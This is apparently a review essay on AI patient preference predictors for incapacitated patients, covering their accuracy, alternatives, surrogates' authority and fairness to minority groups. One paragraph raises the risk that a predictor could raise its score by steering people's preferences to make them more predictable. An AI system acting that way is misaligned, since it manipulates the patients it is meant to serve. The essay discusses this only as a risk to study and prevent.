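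Both sides also misread the accuracy figures for Park's interview-based models. Earp and colleagues cite the models as about 85% accurate and say that a P4 with similar accuracy would be much better than most relatives. Marchegiani, who is sceptical, treats a figure of 84% as the share of preferences the models got right. Both figures are normalised accuracies, which divide the share of answers the models matched by the share people themselves repeated when retested. The models matched only about 68% of answers, which is also the usual figure for relatives, though on different questions.

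Sharadin objects on moral grounds that a system trained only to predict accurately can improve its score by making people more predictable. A video site, for example, may steer its users towards content that makes their next choice easier to guess. A P4 built once from old emails can't do this, because the patient has already written them. The risk is greater if a system interviews people for years while they are well and developers keep retraining it on their answers.

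The risk of changing people's wishes is also greater if they see the system's predictions. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a P4 could fill in a draft advance directive for the person to correct or approve. This could help people who would never start with a blank form. But ACPAgent's participants endorsed nearly half of the recommendations that contradicted what they had just chosen, so a draft might change the wishes it was supposed to record. The software should ask for the person's own answers before showing the draft.

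### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani argues that a P4 is unnecessary when a patient's files contain evidence of what she wanted and unhelpful when they don't. In her example, Alice is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash, and would be completely paralysed if she survived. A month earlier, she messaged a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A P4 trained on her messages would probably predict that she would refuse life support. But her family could read the message themselves, and would also learn when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking.

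If Alice had written nothing relevant, the P4 would still give an answer based on patterns in what other people write, and her family might mistake it for knowledge of Alice. In a third version of the example, Alice spent years in a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, but had recently told a friend she had doubts. A P4 might repeat the older view because it appears more often in her files.

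Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search Alice's files for passages close in meaning to the doctors' question and show her exact words for and against treatment, with dates and sources. Relatives and doctors would then weigh the evidence themselves. The main drawback is that her family could see messages she and her friends had meant to keep private. The retriever could also leave them with a list of conflicting quotations and no idea what to do.

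The dilemma leaves out evidence that is informative only when pieces of it are combined. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, a proxy predicted better when it had a person's 13 past choices, although none was a direct statement of the person's attitude to risk. A retriever could show the 13 choices to a relative, but the relative would still have to work out what they implied.

Marchegiani concedes in a footnote that a P4's accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question, but thinks the P4 would probably have to be much more accurate than the retriever to justify being less transparent. Researchers could compare the two by giving some relatives the quotations, some the prediction and some both, then scoring their answers. They could also run the swap test. If Alice's proxy predicted her choices no better than other people's proxies did, Marchegiani would be right that it was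 not using evidence about Alice.

### Other ways to use the technology

Funer and Hempeler would rather use AI to help people make their own decisions in advance. They accept that predictors may be useful when a patient has left no instructions, but want at least as much effort to go into making such cases rarer. Sharadin goes further and favours strong incentives, such as requiring a directive before someone can receive publicly subsidised non-emergency care. That would produce many more directives, but people who filled them in only to get an appointment might not think much about their answers.

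Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns for advance care planning have had limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that such planning influences end-of-life decisions or makes patients more likely to receive care that fits their goals. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge the mixed record but think that better digital tools could improve it. They may be right, but they too would have to show that their tools work. The two approaches are also compatible, because a person who uses such a tool could give a proxy her answers as evidence for situations her directive doesn't cover.

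Weissglass and colleagues suggest using predictions in best-interests decisions, which are common in intensive care. Funer and Hempeler describe the best-interests standard as based on what a reasonable person would prefer in the circumstances. Evidence about what most people want is clearly relevant to that standard, so the objection to impersonal data is much weaker here. Weissglass and colleagues think AI could make these decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, and they call this use a "safe harbour" in which developers could improve predictors. But a predictor could do well there by using data on what most people prefer, so its success would not show that it could identify one patient's wishes.

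*Patient preference predictors revisited* uses the example of severe brain injury to argue for tools designed around the decisions doctors face and the time they have to make them, rather than predictors that copy advance directives. A correct prediction about long-term tube feeding is little use on the first night, when the question is whether to operate. A proxy might therefore match 90% of a patient's answers and still be no help when the decision has to be made, which affects what a good test should measure.

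### Who should have the last word?

The third premise leaves out who has the right to decide. A pollster who could predict a woman's vote with 99% accuracy would still have no right to fill in her ballot. The son's authority comes from his mother's choice or from the law, and he doesn't have to pass a prediction test to get it.

Funer and Hempeler summarise three roles that Rid and Wendler described for a predictor. It could inform the discussion, set a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or set a strong default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. The predictor's power would differ greatly between these roles, even if its accuracy were the same.

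A higher average match rate is not enough to justify overruling a relative. Suppose the AI system matches 80% of the woman's yes-or-no choices, her son matches 68%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on about 39 decisions in 100, and a rule that always favoured the system would wrongly overrule the son in about 35% of those disagreements. He may also know when he is likely to be right, for instance because she told him exactly what she wanted last week.

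Surrogates seem to want the information a predictor offers without giving up control. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Of these, 21 would support using a population-based predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. One said that "two heads are better than one", and another thought it might reassure surrogates that they were not alone. But 24 thought the surrogate should decide whether to use it.

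Some who would not use it said they chose what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen. Others were confident they already knew what the patient wanted. That confidence may be misplaced, but Howard and colleagues note that it protects surrogates from distress. A predictor that corrected a daughter's mistake could make her doubt every other decision she had made. The sample was small and not random, and the participants were reacting to a description of a tool none of them had used.

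Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which most patients preferred methods that predicted their wishes more accurately to methods that spared their families stress. A patient might therefore want doctors to consult a predictor that her daughter would refuse to look at. Howard and colleagues suggest that patients and surrogates discuss this in advance, and that a patient who can't reach agreement with her surrogate should consider choosing another. A form that records how much leeway a patient gives her surrogate could also record which should prevail if the surrogate's choice differs from the software's prediction.

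Earp and colleagues would use the P4 by default if the patient was known to want it, and otherwise let families decide whether to consider its output. Human surrogates and the medical team would remain responsible for the decision. One of their reviewers doubted that use would stay voluntary, because relatives might feel obliged to consult the P4 and staff might be distressed when they went against its prediction. Earp and colleagues agree that this is a risk and propose small trials to measure the pressure on families.

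Patients with no surrogate may have the most to gain from a P4, because nobody else knows what they would have wanted. They are also a harder case, because there is no one to notice if its prediction is out of character for them.

There can be good reasons besides autonomy to use a predictor. Annoni thinks a predictor could be justified because it honours the patient's identity or eases the burden on relatives. Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of people with a family member in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, rising to nearly 82% of those who had made end-of-life decisions. If developers justify a P4 by the relief it brings, they need to measure relatives' distress as well as the agreement rate, because an accurate prediction might make some relatives feel worse.

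### How 90% agreement can hide 50%

A proxy with high average agreement can still serve a minority badly. Suppose 1,000 people each make one decision, and 100 of them belong to a religious group whose views on life support are rare in the proxy's training data. The proxy matches 90% of decisions overall but only 50% in this group. Suppose also that relatives match 68% of decisions, both in this group and among the other 900 people.

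| | People | Relatives match | Proxy matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious group | 100 | 68 (68%) | 50 (50%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 612 (68%) | 850 (94%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 680 (68%) | 900 (90%) |

Replacing relatives with the proxy would produce 220 more correct decisions overall. But members of the religious group would get 18 fewer, and for them the proxy would do no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. A hospital that saw only the totals would have no reason to treat this group differently.

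A small study could easily miss the problem. If 50 people took part, only about five would belong to the group. A proxy that was guessing would match at least four of those five nearly 19% of the time, and so appear at least 80% accurate. Researchers would have to recruit extra people from the group to get a reliable figure.

In a conceptual paper, Ahmad examines what fairness should mean for AI surrogates. One possible standard is demographic parity, which requires the system to recommend do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders equally often for every group. Black patients in the US are less likely than white patients to have these orders, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of cultural differences in what people want. Ahmad warns that forcing equal rates could erase real differences in patients' wishes.

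That warning is sound, but Ahmad's own audit measures include keeping gaps in outcomes between groups below 5%. If 60% of one group and 40% of another wanted a DNR order, a proxy that was right about everyone would have a gap of 20 points and fail the audit. Comparing the rates of each kind of error between groups, which Ahmad also recommends, is a better standard for a proxy.

Equal error rates would not resolve every concern. Howard and colleagues note that some patients want aggressive treatment partly because they don't trust doctors to do everything possible for them. A proxy that correctly predicted this wish would be reproducing the effects of past mistreatment. It should probably still report the wish and leave the hospital to earn the patient's trust, because the patient does hold the wish, and discounting the wishes of people who distrust hospitals would give them another reason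 for distrust.

Other patients would see the decision as shared rather than as a matter of individual preference. Ahmad discusses Confucian traditions in which families decide together, and the Islamic practice of *shura*, or consultation. A patient from such a background may want her family to decide together, even if they choose differently than she would have alone. If the test offers her only "yes" or "no", it can record a match even when the proxy has ignored her wish for a family decision, which may be what she cares about most.

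Ahmad expects models built from one patient's data to represent minority values much better than models trained on populations. This is plausible, but it depends on how much usable data the patient has left. Someone who rarely writes emails, or who talks about death only with her family and in a language the system handles badly, may get a proxy that defaults to the majority's view.

Reporting accuracy by race or religion won't identify everyone a proxy fails, either. An atheist who wants treatment in a permanent coma may share no demographic trait with the few other people who want it. Researchers can use people's prior choices to find those who disagreed with the majority, and report how often the proxy was right about them.
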